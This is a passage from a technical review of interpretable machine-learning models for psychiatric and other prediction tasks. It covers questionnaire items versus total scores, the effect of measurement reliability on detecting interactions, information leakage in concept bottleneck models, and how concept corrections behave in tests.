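| PHQ-9 | Naive Bayes | 0.832 | 0.818 |

Using the total score, which weights every answer equally, lowered AUC by 0 to 4 points on these questionnaires. Only the QIDS-16 gained much from a trained model, and its best model was a logistic regression with readable weights. Naive Bayes is also simple, since it combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were unrelated within each group. Most of the lost AUC could be recovered without a black box.

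The gain looks larger when the comparison uses a poor cut-off. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people with and without an episode, was 0.79 with the standard QIDS-16 cut-off of 6 and 0.87 with the logistic regression. Raising the cut-off to 9, which suited this sample better, increased the balanced accuracy of the QIDS-16 total to 0.82.

The absolute figures may be too high. The 1,030 assessments came from 505 participants in two trials, so a random split could put the same person in both the training and test sets. The psychologists who conducted the diagnostic interviews also rated the QIDS-16 and HAM-D-17, which may partly explain why these two scales predict the diagnosis better than the PHQ-9.

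Individual questionnaire items can matter more for predicting outcomes further in the future. *The importance of transdiagnostic symptom level assessment to understanding prognosis* pooled six depression trials and compared linear regression on two total scores with an elastic net on the individual items. An elastic net is a linear model with a penalty that shrinks its weights and sets some to zero. The comparison used R², the share of the variation in later symptoms that a model explains.

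| Follow-up | Patients | R², items | R², totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 months | 2,646 | 0.146 | 0.143 |
| 6–8 months | 1,297 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| 9–12 months | 1,110 | 0.161 | 0.126 |

Pessimism was the most important item at all three times. The advantage appears only at the last follow-up, which has the fewest patients, so it needs confirming elsewhere.

Using a total score instead of individual answers also loses more accuracy when the scale was designed for another purpose. *A bottom-up approach dramatically increases the predictability of body mass* predicts body mass from items selected from 694 personality questions, and its title describes the improvement over broad personality traits as dramatic. Nobody designed those traits to predict body weight, whereas the PHQ-9 total is supposed to measure depression.

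#### Labels that come from the same form

Item-level studies can look impressive because their inputs include part of the answer. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Item Pairing Predictiveness for Prescreening Depressive Symptomatology* searches for the two PHQ-9 items that best predict a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more. This is a sensible way to shorten the form, but the two items are part of the total, so the result doesn't show how well they would predict a diagnosis. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?*, report an AUC of 0.841 for a random forest that predicts suicidal ideation from all nine items. The ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so the forest should at least predict better than that item alone.

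### Linear models against black boxes

Other studies fit a linear model and a black box to the same survey data. Hentati Isacsson, Johansson and Kaldo (2026), in *Latent trait or sum score*, used weekly questionnaire totals from the first four weeks of online therapy to predict 6,464 patients' symptoms at the end of treatment. *Predicting Psychological Flourishing Among Psychologists* used six self-compassion scores and background variables. *Self-Efficacy as a Common Pathway* predicted procrastination from four scale scores, including one for perfectionism.

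| Predicted outcome | Measure | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms after therapy | RMSE on a 0–1 scale (lower is better) | 0.1318 | 0.1322 |
| Flourishing | R² | 0.273 | 0.282 |
| Procrastination | R² | 0.44 | 0.42 |

None of these differences is big enough to matter. But both models received scale scores, so the studies compare label predictors behind the same bottleneck. They don't show how accurately a forest could predict from the individual answers.

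Jankowsky, Steger and Schroeders (2023), in *Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents*, come closer to that test. They used several hundred variables about 7,347 British 17-year-olds, from personality to drug use and family life. An elastic net and gradient boosting both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.76 with data from three years earlier and 0.85 with data from the same survey wave, and both beat ordinary logistic regression. Since the elastic net is also linear, the ordinary regression probably did worse because it overfitted, rather than because it couldn't represent curves and interactions. It is easy to confuse these two explanations when boosting is compared only with unpenalised regression.

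Jankowsky and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Among 8,998 Dutch students, a random forest had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and a penalised linear model 0.68. A rule that flagged everyone who had reported suicidal thoughts or attempts at the start scored 0.64, so one yes/no concept did almost as well as the forest. In a Scottish sample, logistic regression was close to guessing at 0.51 and a random forest reached 0.66, but only 50 participants had attempted suicide.

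Neural networks have no obvious advantage on such data either. *Comparing machine learning and artificial neural network models in psychological research* found that neural networks varied more in performance between training runs than random forests did, and recommended logistic regression and random forests for moderate sample sizes.

These ties contrast with the results on depressed patients' hospital codes, where a random forest clearly did better. One reason may be that a questionnaire already reduces a person's state to a few graded answers.

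### How measurement error hides curves and interactions

Jacobucci and Grimm (2020), in *Machine Learning and Psychological Research*, offer another explanation for the ties. They argue that errors in psychological measurement prevent flexible models from finding nonlinear relationships that may exist. In their simulations, the choice between machine learning and regression depended on the quality of measurement, whatever the sample size.

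Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. Zhang (2024), in *The Effect of Feature Reliability on the Generalization of Machine Learning Models*, writes the usual model as

X = √r · T + e

where T is the person's true level, X the observed score, r the reliability, and e random error with variance 1 − r. If T follows a normal distribution with variance 1, the best estimate of T from X is √r · X, which captures a share r of the variation in T. Now suppose the outcome depends on the product of two unrelated traits, T₁ · T₂, so that stress is harmful mainly for people with little support. The best estimate of the product is r · X₁ · X₂, which captures only r².

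Suppose that straight-line effects would explain 30% of the variation in an outcome under perfect measurement, and an interaction another 10%.

| Reliability | Explained by straight-line effects | Added by the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 8.1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.5% |

The middle column shows what linear regression captures, and the last column shows the most that a forest could add. At a reliability of 0.5, three-quarters of the forest's possible advantage is gone, and the forest still has to pick out the rest from many false patterns. A larger sample makes that easier but can't restore what measurement error removed. Hentati Isacsson and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation by McNamara and colleagues in which increasing the sample from 4,000 to 100,000 people barely improved predictions from unreliable measures, and forests did no better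 than regression even though the true relationship was nonlinear.

The same arithmetic helps explain why totals do so well. If nine items all measure one trait and correlate at 0.4 with each other, one item has a reliability of 0.4, while their sum has

(9 × 0.4) / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 0.86

An interaction between single items from two different scales would keep 0.4² = 16% of its strength, while an interaction between the two scales' totals would keep 73%. The total doesn't show how Person A and Person B differ, but it averages out much of the noise in their answers.

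#### Replies and other explanations

*The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) reports simulations in which reliability had very little influence on predictive accuracy when effects were weak, as they often are in psychology. This is compatible with the calculation above. If a trait explains 2% of an outcome, lowering its reliability to 0.7 leaves 1.4%, a difference too small to notice in a prediction.

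Better measurement hasn't always improved predictions. Hentati Isacsson and colleagues replaced the totals with scores from a Rasch model, which estimates each person's underlying trait from items that fit together well. They kept only 15 of the 64 original questions. RMSE rose slightly for all models, from 0.1318 to 0.1389 for linear regression, and the forest still had no advantage. But the shorter forms were more consistent and also carried less information, and each version predicted its own final score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. It provides better evidence that a questionnaire can lose about three-quarters of its questions and remain nearly as predictive.

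Zhang found that unreliable inputs also make models overfit. On data from 607 programming students and 1,730 school pupils in Shanghai, the gap between training and test performance was larger with less reliable variables, especially for random forests and XGBoost. But the reliable and unreliable variables measured different things, so reliability may not be the only cause.

The relationships may also be close to linear. *Never miss a beep*, which predicts whether people will answer prompts on their phones, found that a random forest did no better than linear models and gives both explanations. Either one would produce this result. Researchers can check whether their data could have revealed an interaction by simulating an outcome with a known one, adding noise to match the reliability of their scales, and testing whether the forest detects it.

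Noise in predicted concepts has the same effect as noise in answers. When a language model gets only about 42% of BDI-II items exactly right, interactions between those items will be hard to detect, and a complicated label predictor has little signal to learn from. Making the symptom scores more accurate, or averaging them over several weeks of posts, is likely to help more than replacing the sum with a neural network.

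## Recovering lost accuracy and checking for leakage

More accurate concept scores can't recover information that the concept list omits, such as complaints about price in the restaurant example. To use that information, builders can give the label predictor a vector of numbers for each concept, add extra unnamed values, or add a side channel that bypasses the concepts. These methods often close most of the accuracy gap with a black-box model, but they make it harder to tell how much of a prediction comes from the concepts.

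### A vector for each concept

An ordinary bottleneck passes on one number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, pass on a vector instead, with 16 numbers per concept in their image models. The model works in four steps:

1. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent".
2. A small scoring function reads both vectors and outputs p, the probability that the concept is present. Training compares p with the concept label.
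3. The model mixes the two vectors: ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
4. A linear layer predicts the answer from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

Suppose each vector has two numbers. For a review that praises the room, the network computes c⁺ = (2.0, 0.5), c⁻ = (−1.0, 0.3) and p = 0.8, so the mixed vector is (1.4, 0.46). A second review praises the room equally but complains about the bill. It gets the same p and c⁻, but its c⁺ is (2.0, −1.5), so the mixed vector is (1.4, −1.14). Someone reading the probabilities sees the same value for pleasant ambience in both reviews, but the label predictor receives two different vectors, and the second number can carry information about the price.

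To correct a concept, a person sets p to 0 or 1, and the model then uses only one of the two vectors. The training program corrects each concept this way with probability 0.25, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the design on three artificial tasks and two sets of photographs. In the XOR task, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. In the trigonometry task, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the answer is whether two of those numbers have a positive sum. In the dot task, the concepts are which side of a fixed line each of two random arrows points to, and the answer is whether the arrows are less than 90° apart. The face task combines eight yes/no attributes into 256 classes, but the concepts cover only six of these attributes.

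The table gives task accuracy in per cent. The second column is a calculation of the highest accuracy that correct yes/no concepts would allow.

| Task | Ceiling for correct concepts | Black box | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Extra unnamed values | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 75 | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
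| Dot | 75 | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Birds | 100 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| Faces | at least 25 | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The dot task is the clearest case of leakage. Two arrows on the same side of the line are less than 90° apart three-quarters of the time, so predictions from the concepts alone can be at most 75% accurate. The model with concept vectors scored 97.1%, so at least 22 points came from information that the concept labels don't contain.

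The two XOR concepts fully determine the label, and the ordinary bottlenecks failed only because a linear label predictor can't express "exactly one of these is true". The model with concept vectors also has a linear label predictor, so it can succeed only if the vector for one concept also carries information about the other concept or the label. A four-row lookup table used as the label predictor would have solved the task without vectors.

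On the birds, the concept vectors beat the black box by 3.7 points. But that black box was much weaker than the one Galliamov and colleagues later used, and it was trained without concept labels. When the researchers kept only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, chosen at random, accuracy was almost the same, at 76.8%. The vectors for "has white wings" form one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without, and within each cluster, birds of the same species lie close together. This suggests that one concept's vector can already identify the species, so the other concepts add little.

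Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see this structure as a sign of richer, more interpretable concepts. They also found that a linear model could predict the 84 omitted concepts from the 28 vectors with 94.3% accuracy. This makes the vectors useful for other tasks, but it also means that the vector for one concept can contain information about many others. Their main measure of interpretability groups similar vectors and checks whether each group shares the same concept label. On the bird data, the concept vectors scored highest, at 86.1. A network trained with no concepts scored 82.1, slightly above the ordinary bottlenecks, so a high score doesn't show that a model reasons from its concepts.

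### Extra values with no names

A hybrid bottleneck keeps one number per concept and adds unlabeled units that are trained only to improve the final answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added 1,680 of these units to 112 bird concepts to make the hybrid as wide as the model with concept vectors.

As the table shows, the hybrid was about as accurate as the concept vectors on every task except the birds, where its results varied widely between runs. With the 28 randomly chosen concepts, it reached 77.2%, slightly more than the concept vectors. But correcting its named concepts barely changed its accuracy, which suggests the label predictor had learned to rely on the unnamed values.

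Language models with a bottleneck also seem to need an unnamed part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose internal state is the sum of contributions from known concepts, contributions from unknown concepts, and a residual that makes up any difference. Removing the residual lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four options, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The developers kept the residual, even though removing it necessarily raised the share of the internal state that came from concepts to 100%.

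### A side channel around the concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a network that someone has already trained, and freeze it. For each concept, they collect 50 images that show it and 50 that don't. A linear classifier separates the network's internal vectors for the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's vector v. For a new image with internal vector e(x), the concept value is

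e(x) · v / ‖v‖²

A sparse linear model predicts the answer from these values. The example images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label the training images for every concept. On the bird images, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed about 20 times as many concept labels to reach similar accuracy.

If the concepts aren't enough, the builder freezes this bottleneck and fits a second linear model r directly to e(x):

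final score = f(concept values) + r(e(x))

In the restaurant example, the reviewer who loved the room but was furious about the bill had a concept score of 1.0 and a 0.73 chance of a good rating. A side channel that contributed −2.5 would lower the score to −1.5 and the chance to 0.18. A user could see that something outside the concepts had changed the prediction, but not that it was the price.

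| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 10 classes | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| Everyday objects, 100 classes | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Objects in cluttered scenes | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
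| Skin lesions (ISIC) | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

With 100 classes, the side channel recovered 16 of the 18 points of accuracy lost. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that it matches the original network in every case, but three of the scores are about 2 points lower. Replacing the 170 concepts with 527, using vectors from CLIP's text encoder, recovered much of the loss without the side channel, raising the concepts-only model's accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600.

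We can learn very little about the concepts from the side channel's success. On the everyday objects, the original classifier was a linear model on e(x), so r could in principle reproduce it without the concepts. Training the concept part first and then freezing it makes this less likely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the side channel mostly changed predictions the concept part was unsure about. Even so, it had to change at least 16% of the predictions to raise accuracy from 0.520 to 0.680.

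A side channel can also let a model keep using a clue that a builder has deleted from the concepts. In one experiment, the training photographs showed an object only alongside an irrelevant one, such as a table with a dog, and the test photographs showed it without the second object. The researchers set the misleading concept's weight to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Averaged over ten such cases, accuracy on the affected class rose by 9.3 points without the side channel and 5.8 points with it. The gap was much smaller in another set of cases, where people chose which concepts to delete and the gains were 9.9 and 9.4 points, respectively.

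*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports smaller benefits from the same kind of side channel. The datasets chosen were ones on which post-hoc bottlenecks responded poorly to corrections. Adding the side channel slightly improved average predictive performance but made no significant difference to how much corrections helped.

### Leakage behind perfect concept accuracy

A side channel is visible in the model's design, but leakage can also pass through a single named concept, and concept accuracy doesn't reveal it. Suppose a model is used to screen 100 texts for signs of depression using one concept, "mentions poor sleep". Every text mentions poor sleep, and half the writers are depressed.

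| Writers | Texts | Correct concept value | Predicted probability | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Not depressed | 50 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model marks the concept as present in every text, so its concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that outputs "depressed" for scores above 0.75 is also 100% accurate. But the concept is true of all 100 texts, so it can't separate the two groups. If the model passes on only yes or no, the label predictor receives the same input for every text, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

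The difference between 0.9 and 0.6 could be harmless if the depressed writers describe worse sleep and the score reflects severity. Something similar happens in the trigonometry task, where yes/no concepts allow 75% accuracy but an ordinary soft bottleneck reached 98.4%. The concepts record only the signs of the hidden numbers, while the soft scores can also reflect their sizes. A builder who wants severity to count should have people grade it, as on the PHQ-9, so that users know what a high value means.

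### What researchers found in 2021 and 2022

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that concepts with no bearing on the answer can still support accurate predictions. In one example, a model predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. The correct concept values are therefore always "no", but soft values can vary with the digit and reveal whether it is odd or even. The paper suggests treating much higher accuracy with soft values than with hard ones as a sign that the concept list is unsuitable.

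*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models with only one concept each and compared them with an oracle, a predictor given the concept's correct value. Independent and sequential models did about as well as the oracle, as expected. The joint model's error was much lower than the oracle's and stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 whichever concept was used. Since the choice of concept hardly affected the error, most of the useful information must have come from somewhere other than the concept.

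Sequential training also showed some signs of leakage. The researchers computed saliency maps, which show how much each part of the input affects a prediction. Neither the joint nor the sequential model's maps correlated strongly with the oracle's. This is weaker evidence than the error rates, because saliency maps are only a rough guide to what a network uses.

Rounding the concept values stopped leakage in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). On artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design, a model with soft (unrounded) concepts was highly accurate, but rounding them reduced accuracy to about 0.5, the level of guessing. The study also averaged the predictions of many randomly thinned copies of the network, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Averaging soft predictions still leaked information, so the study recommends rounding before averaging.

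But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may occur with any form of concept value. Even hard values can leak information about the label when some of them are wrong. In the sleep example, suppose the model wrongly outputs "no" for 20 of the 50 writers who aren't depressed and "yes" for everyone else. Concept accuracy is 80%, and a label predictor that treats "no" as "not depressed" and "yes" as "depressed" is right for 70 of the 100 texts, although it could get only 50 right from the correct values. With dozens of concepts, a few mistakes on each could reveal a lot about the label. Training the concept values to be uncorrelated didn't fully prevent leakage either, because one value could still encode several concepts.

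*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from the problem that the most accurate bottleneck models use soft concepts. It proposes models that predict concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones, and that add a side channel for information missing from the concept list.

### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) bases its measures of leakage on mutual information, I(A; B), the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is enough to settle a yes/no question with even odds.

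Their concepts-task leakage score concerns what a predicted concept value ĉ reveals about the answer y beyond what the correct value c reveals. In its simplest form, the comparison is

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

In the sleep example, the correct value is always 1, so it gives no information about who is depressed, while the predicted probability identifies the depressed writers exactly. The leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most possible for two equal groups. If only 40 of the 50 depressed writers get 0.9, along with 10 of the others, then predicting depression whenever the probability is above 0.75 is right 80% of the time, but the leakage is only 0.28 bits. Leakage that looks small can therefore still allow quite accurate predictions.

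The interconcept leakage score concerns what the value for one concept reveals about another. Poor sleep and tiredness often occur together, so even correct values share some information, and the comparison has to subtract it:

I(ĉ_sleep; c_tired) − I(c_sleep; c_tired)

If the correct sleep and tiredness values share 0.10 bits of information and the predicted sleep score carries 0.35 bits about tiredness, the excess is 0.25 bits. The sleep score then partly encodes tiredness, so a person who changes it also changes the information about tiredness that the label predictor receives.

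Parisini and colleagues report that their two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. The sleep example shows why the scores should predict this. If a reader corrects every value to exactly 1, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 disappears, and task accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though every correction was right.

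Parisini and colleagues also applied the scores to models with concept vectors. These models have concepts-task leakage by design, because each vector is meant to carry more information than its concept label. The researchers found interconcept leakage as well, which fits the bird results, where 28 vectors could predict 84 other concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also identify the main causes of leakage and offer guidelines for reducing it. The table lists causes seen in the experiments and examples above, with a remedy for each.

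| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The list omits information that the answer depends on | Arrows in the dot task | Add concepts for the missing information |
| The label predictor is too simple for the way the concepts combine | XOR with a linear layer | Use a small decision tree or add products of concepts |
| Joint training rewards concept values for predicting the answer | Models with a single concept | Train sequentially or independently, or raise λ |
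| Concept values can vary in ways the labels don't cover | Digits that are never 4 or 5 | Pass on yes/no values, or collect graded labels |
| The concept labels depend on the answer | CB-LLM's correction step | Label the concepts without looking at the answer |

### Tests for a builder

The results below are for an invented depression classifier with nine soft concepts and equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people.

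| Version | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 82% |
| Concept values rounded to yes/no, label predictor refitted | 74% |
| Flexible classifier trained on correct yes/no values | 76% |
| Original design, retrained with shuffled concept labels | 70% |

Rounding is the easiest test to run, since it needs no new concept labels and no changes to the concept predictor. The builder must refit the label predictor on the rounded training values, because weights learned for probabilities may not suit zeros and ones. Here rounding lowers accuracy by 8 points, though leakage may not account for the whole drop.

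A flexible classifier such as boosted trees, trained on correct concept values, estimates the highest accuracy the concept list allows. The model beats this estimate by 6 points despite making mistakes about the concepts, which is strong evidence of leakage if the reference labels are good. Saralajew and colleagues found a much larger difference on the bird data, where accuracy was 37.5% with the human labels and more than 70% for published models. A model that scores below the estimate may still leak, because its concept mistakes can lower accuracy by more than leakage raises it.

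Shuffling the concept labels among the training cases keeps each concept equally common but removes its connection with the text. Accuracy should then fall to about 50% if the bottleneck is tight. The invented model still reaches 70%, so it can evidently pass on a lot of information whatever its concepts mean. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the concept names with nonsense, which tests the same thing when a language or vision model supplies the scores. Both tests show how much the design can leak, which may be more than it leaks with sensible concepts.

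The leakage scores can show which concepts are responsible. Predicted values are usually continuous, so mutual information has to be estimated, for example by dividing the values into ten ranges. Small samples make these estimates too high. With 100 cases, ten ranges and a yes/no answer, unrelated values would appear to share about 0.065 bits. Shuffling the answers and recalculating several times gives a baseline to subtract. The calculation needs a test set with correct concept labels, and several hundred cases would be much safer than 100.

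A concept predictor should also ignore parts of the input unrelated to the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) alters irrelevant features and measures whether the concept predictions change. Many widely used models fail this test because their concept predictors can't always tell distinct concepts apart. For a text model, a builder could keep the sentence about sleep, rewrite the ones about work and family, and check whether the score for "mentions poor sleep" stays the same.

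### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage must lose accuracy, and people are unlikely to use a model that is much worse than the alternative. The paper recommends controlling leakage instead, and calls it benign if the extra information covers what the concepts omit and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. In the restaurant example, an unnamed value that carries the price would be benign as long as the ambience value still represented ambience.

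To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. For each training case, the program replaces all the predicted concepts with their correct values, leaves any unnamed values alone, and penalises a wrong answer:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(correct concepts, unnamed values), y)

Since the correct concepts are already available, the unnamed values lower this loss mainly by supplying information the concepts lack. The label predictor also learns to use correct concept values. Independent training is the extreme case, in which this loss term outweighs all the others. The extra calculation increased the training time of a model with concept vectors by about 10%.

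The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model was an independent bottleneck with very little leakage, and the other was a hybrid with 500 unnamed values and the new loss term.

| Measure | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid's accuracy also rose when the researcher corrected its concepts. To check whether the hybrid used the concepts in the usual way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the new loss term, the average overlap was 2.0.

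These results disprove the claim that leakage always makes concepts inaccurate or corrections useless. They are less convincing about interpretability, because the five largest weights can match while the other values decide the prediction. For example, five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a score, while 500 unnamed values of 1 with weights of 0.1 add 50. Reporting the total contribution of the unnamed values would show how much they matter. They probably matter a great deal, since the gain is almost 26 points.

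Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model with an incomplete concept list can't fully explain its predictions, even without leakage, but this confuses explaining a prediction with explaining the actual outcome. A strict bottleneck with no price concept can't explain why a reviewer gave a bad rating, but its concept values fully explain its own prediction because they determine it. Checking whether a model treated a patient fairly requires an explanation of the model's prediction, and a leaky model can give only part of it.

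The experiment also makes the strict model look worse than it usually would, because it kept 7 of the 28 groups of bird concepts at random. A builder would keep the most useful groups and add more if accuracy was poor. The argument is stronger when nobody can name the missing concepts, or when labelling them would cost too much. It is also a reason to test models with incomplete concept lists, as the paper recommends, since some leaky designs respond to corrections only when the list is complete.

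For psychiatric data, the most important risk is that leaked information can include shortcuts that fail on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this risk as legitimate and doesn't try to refute it. It is probably why the free tenth unit in the Reddit depression model made some transfers worse. Unnamed units can also memorise a small dataset. To prevent this on a set of scene photographs with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training.

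When a strict model is too inaccurate to use, a separate side channel is safer than leakage inside the named concepts, because a builder can switch the side channel off but can't remove the extra information hidden in a sleep score without changing the score. The builder should report accuracy with the concepts alone, with the side channel alone and with both, and show users how much the side channel contributed to each prediction. Repeating the three measurements on data from another clinic or website would show whether the accuracy gain persists there.

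## Correcting concepts and testing the model with users

When a concept bottleneck model predicts the wrong value for a concept in a review or an X-ray, a user can correct that value and get a new answer. In simulations where every correction is right, a few corrections make the predictions much more accurate. Tests with real people have found smaller gains, and sometimes none, partly because many users never correct any concepts.

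### What to enter as a correction

The right value to enter depends on what the label predictor receives. Suppose the restaurant model predicts that a review describes a pleasant ambience, and a reader wants to confirm or reject that prediction. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Label predictor receives | Model's value | Enter for "no" | Enter for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
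| Probability | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw score | 2.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |

If concepts have yes/no values, a user's correction changes the prediction only when the user disagrees with the model. Confirming a concept also changes the prediction slightly if the values are probabilities, because the value rises from, for example, 0.88 to 1. If the concept predictor rarely outputs anything close to 1, a label predictor that learned from its outputs will have been trained on few such values.

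Raw scores have no obvious value for "no", since a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, or "undecided". In their bird models, Koh and colleagues entered the 5th percentile of the concept's training scores for "no" and the 95th percentile for "yes". This can fail for rare concepts. If only 3% of texts mention self-harm, the 95th percentile is probably the score of a text that doesn't mention it. The median score of the training cases labelled "yes" would be safer.

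Koh and colleagues also grouped related bird concepts, so that one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour values at once. A depression model could group "sleeps too little" and "sleeps too much" in the same way.

An intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything about the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which can help predict arthritis without causing it. Similarly, if changing "mentions poor sleep" to "no" lowers the predicted risk of depression, the user learns how the model uses that concept, but not whether treating insomnia would prevent depression.

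Users of an ordinary bottleneck can enter only what is on the concept list. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by using a large language model as the label predictor. The language model receives the names of the detected concepts, a few worked examples and a shortlist of classes. In one example, it mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet. It corrected its answer after being told that the bird had a forward-arching feather on its head, a feature that was not among the detected concepts.

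On the bird photographs, replacing the usual label predictor with the language model raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5%, compared with 82.5% for a black-box model. But nobody can see directly how a language model weighs the concepts. It may also accept a user's wrong correction, so a builder should test it with both false and true corrections.

### Which concept to check first

Checking every concept takes time, so the order matters. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a held-out set of cases to set one fixed order for all patients. For the birds, they chose concept groups at random, and they note that many of the resulting questions were probably irrelevant to the bird. CooP, an earlier method that He and colleagues mention, uses the model's uncertainty about its concepts to decide when to ask the user.

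Uncertainty alone can waste questions on concepts that barely affect the answer. With a linear label predictor that receives probabilities, a builder can also take the weights into account. If a concept has probability p and weight w, a correct "yes" moves the score by w(1 − p), and a correct "no" moves it by wp in the other direction. The average size of the move is

p · |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) · |w|p = 2|w|p(1 − p)

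The table applies this to three concepts from an invented depression model.

| Concept | Probability | Weight | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions poor sleep | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Sounds hopeless | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.64 |
| Mentions self-harm | 0.99 | 3.0 | 0.06 |

The model's prediction for sleep is the least certain, but checking hopelessness would change the score about three times as much as checking sleep. Self-harm comes last because its prediction is almost certain, although a clinic might want someone to check it every time for safety.

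The quality of this ranking depends on the quality of the probabilities. If the model gets a concept wrong with high confidence, that concept stays at the bottom of the list, where nobody checks it. Asking users to check an occasional concept at random would show how often this happens.

### Simulations with perfect corrections

In the simulations by Koh and colleagues, a program replaced predicted concept values with reference values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced RMSE from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of concepts.

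The independent model, whose label predictor learns from reference values, gained the most from corrections. On the X-rays, it was slightly worse than the other models before any corrections and better than them once all ten values were correct. The joint model whose λ was too small got slightly worse with corrections.

Replacing the X-ray model's label predictor, a small neural network, with a linear layer also made corrections less effective, even though the two versions were about equally accurate without corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Accuracy without corrections is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will respond to them, so a builder should run the simulation separately for each candidate model.

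The program's corrections were all right by construction, whereas a person might misread an X-ray, overlook a mistake or tire of checking. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason, although they did leave a concept uncorrected when the relevant part of the bird was out of sight.

It is also hard to tell from the X-ray results whether the model would benefit a clinic. The corrected values mostly came from a single radiologist, and radiologists use the same signs to grade the knee, so someone who has just assessed two of those signs may already know the grade. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model together might beat either one alone, but say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

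### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Corrections should be most useful when the input differs from the training data, since the model then makes more mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that some of the most accurate designs respond badly to corrections on such inputs. They added random specks to test photographs and then corrected the concepts in random order.

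With an ordinary bottleneck, correcting every concept raised accuracy on the noisy photographs to the level for clean ones, because nothing from the noisy image reaches the label predictor once every value has been replaced. With concept vectors, accuracy on the noisy photographs stayed much lower even after every correction. A correction only selects the "present" or the "absent" vector, and the network computes both from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and they also found it in models with unnamed values and side channels.

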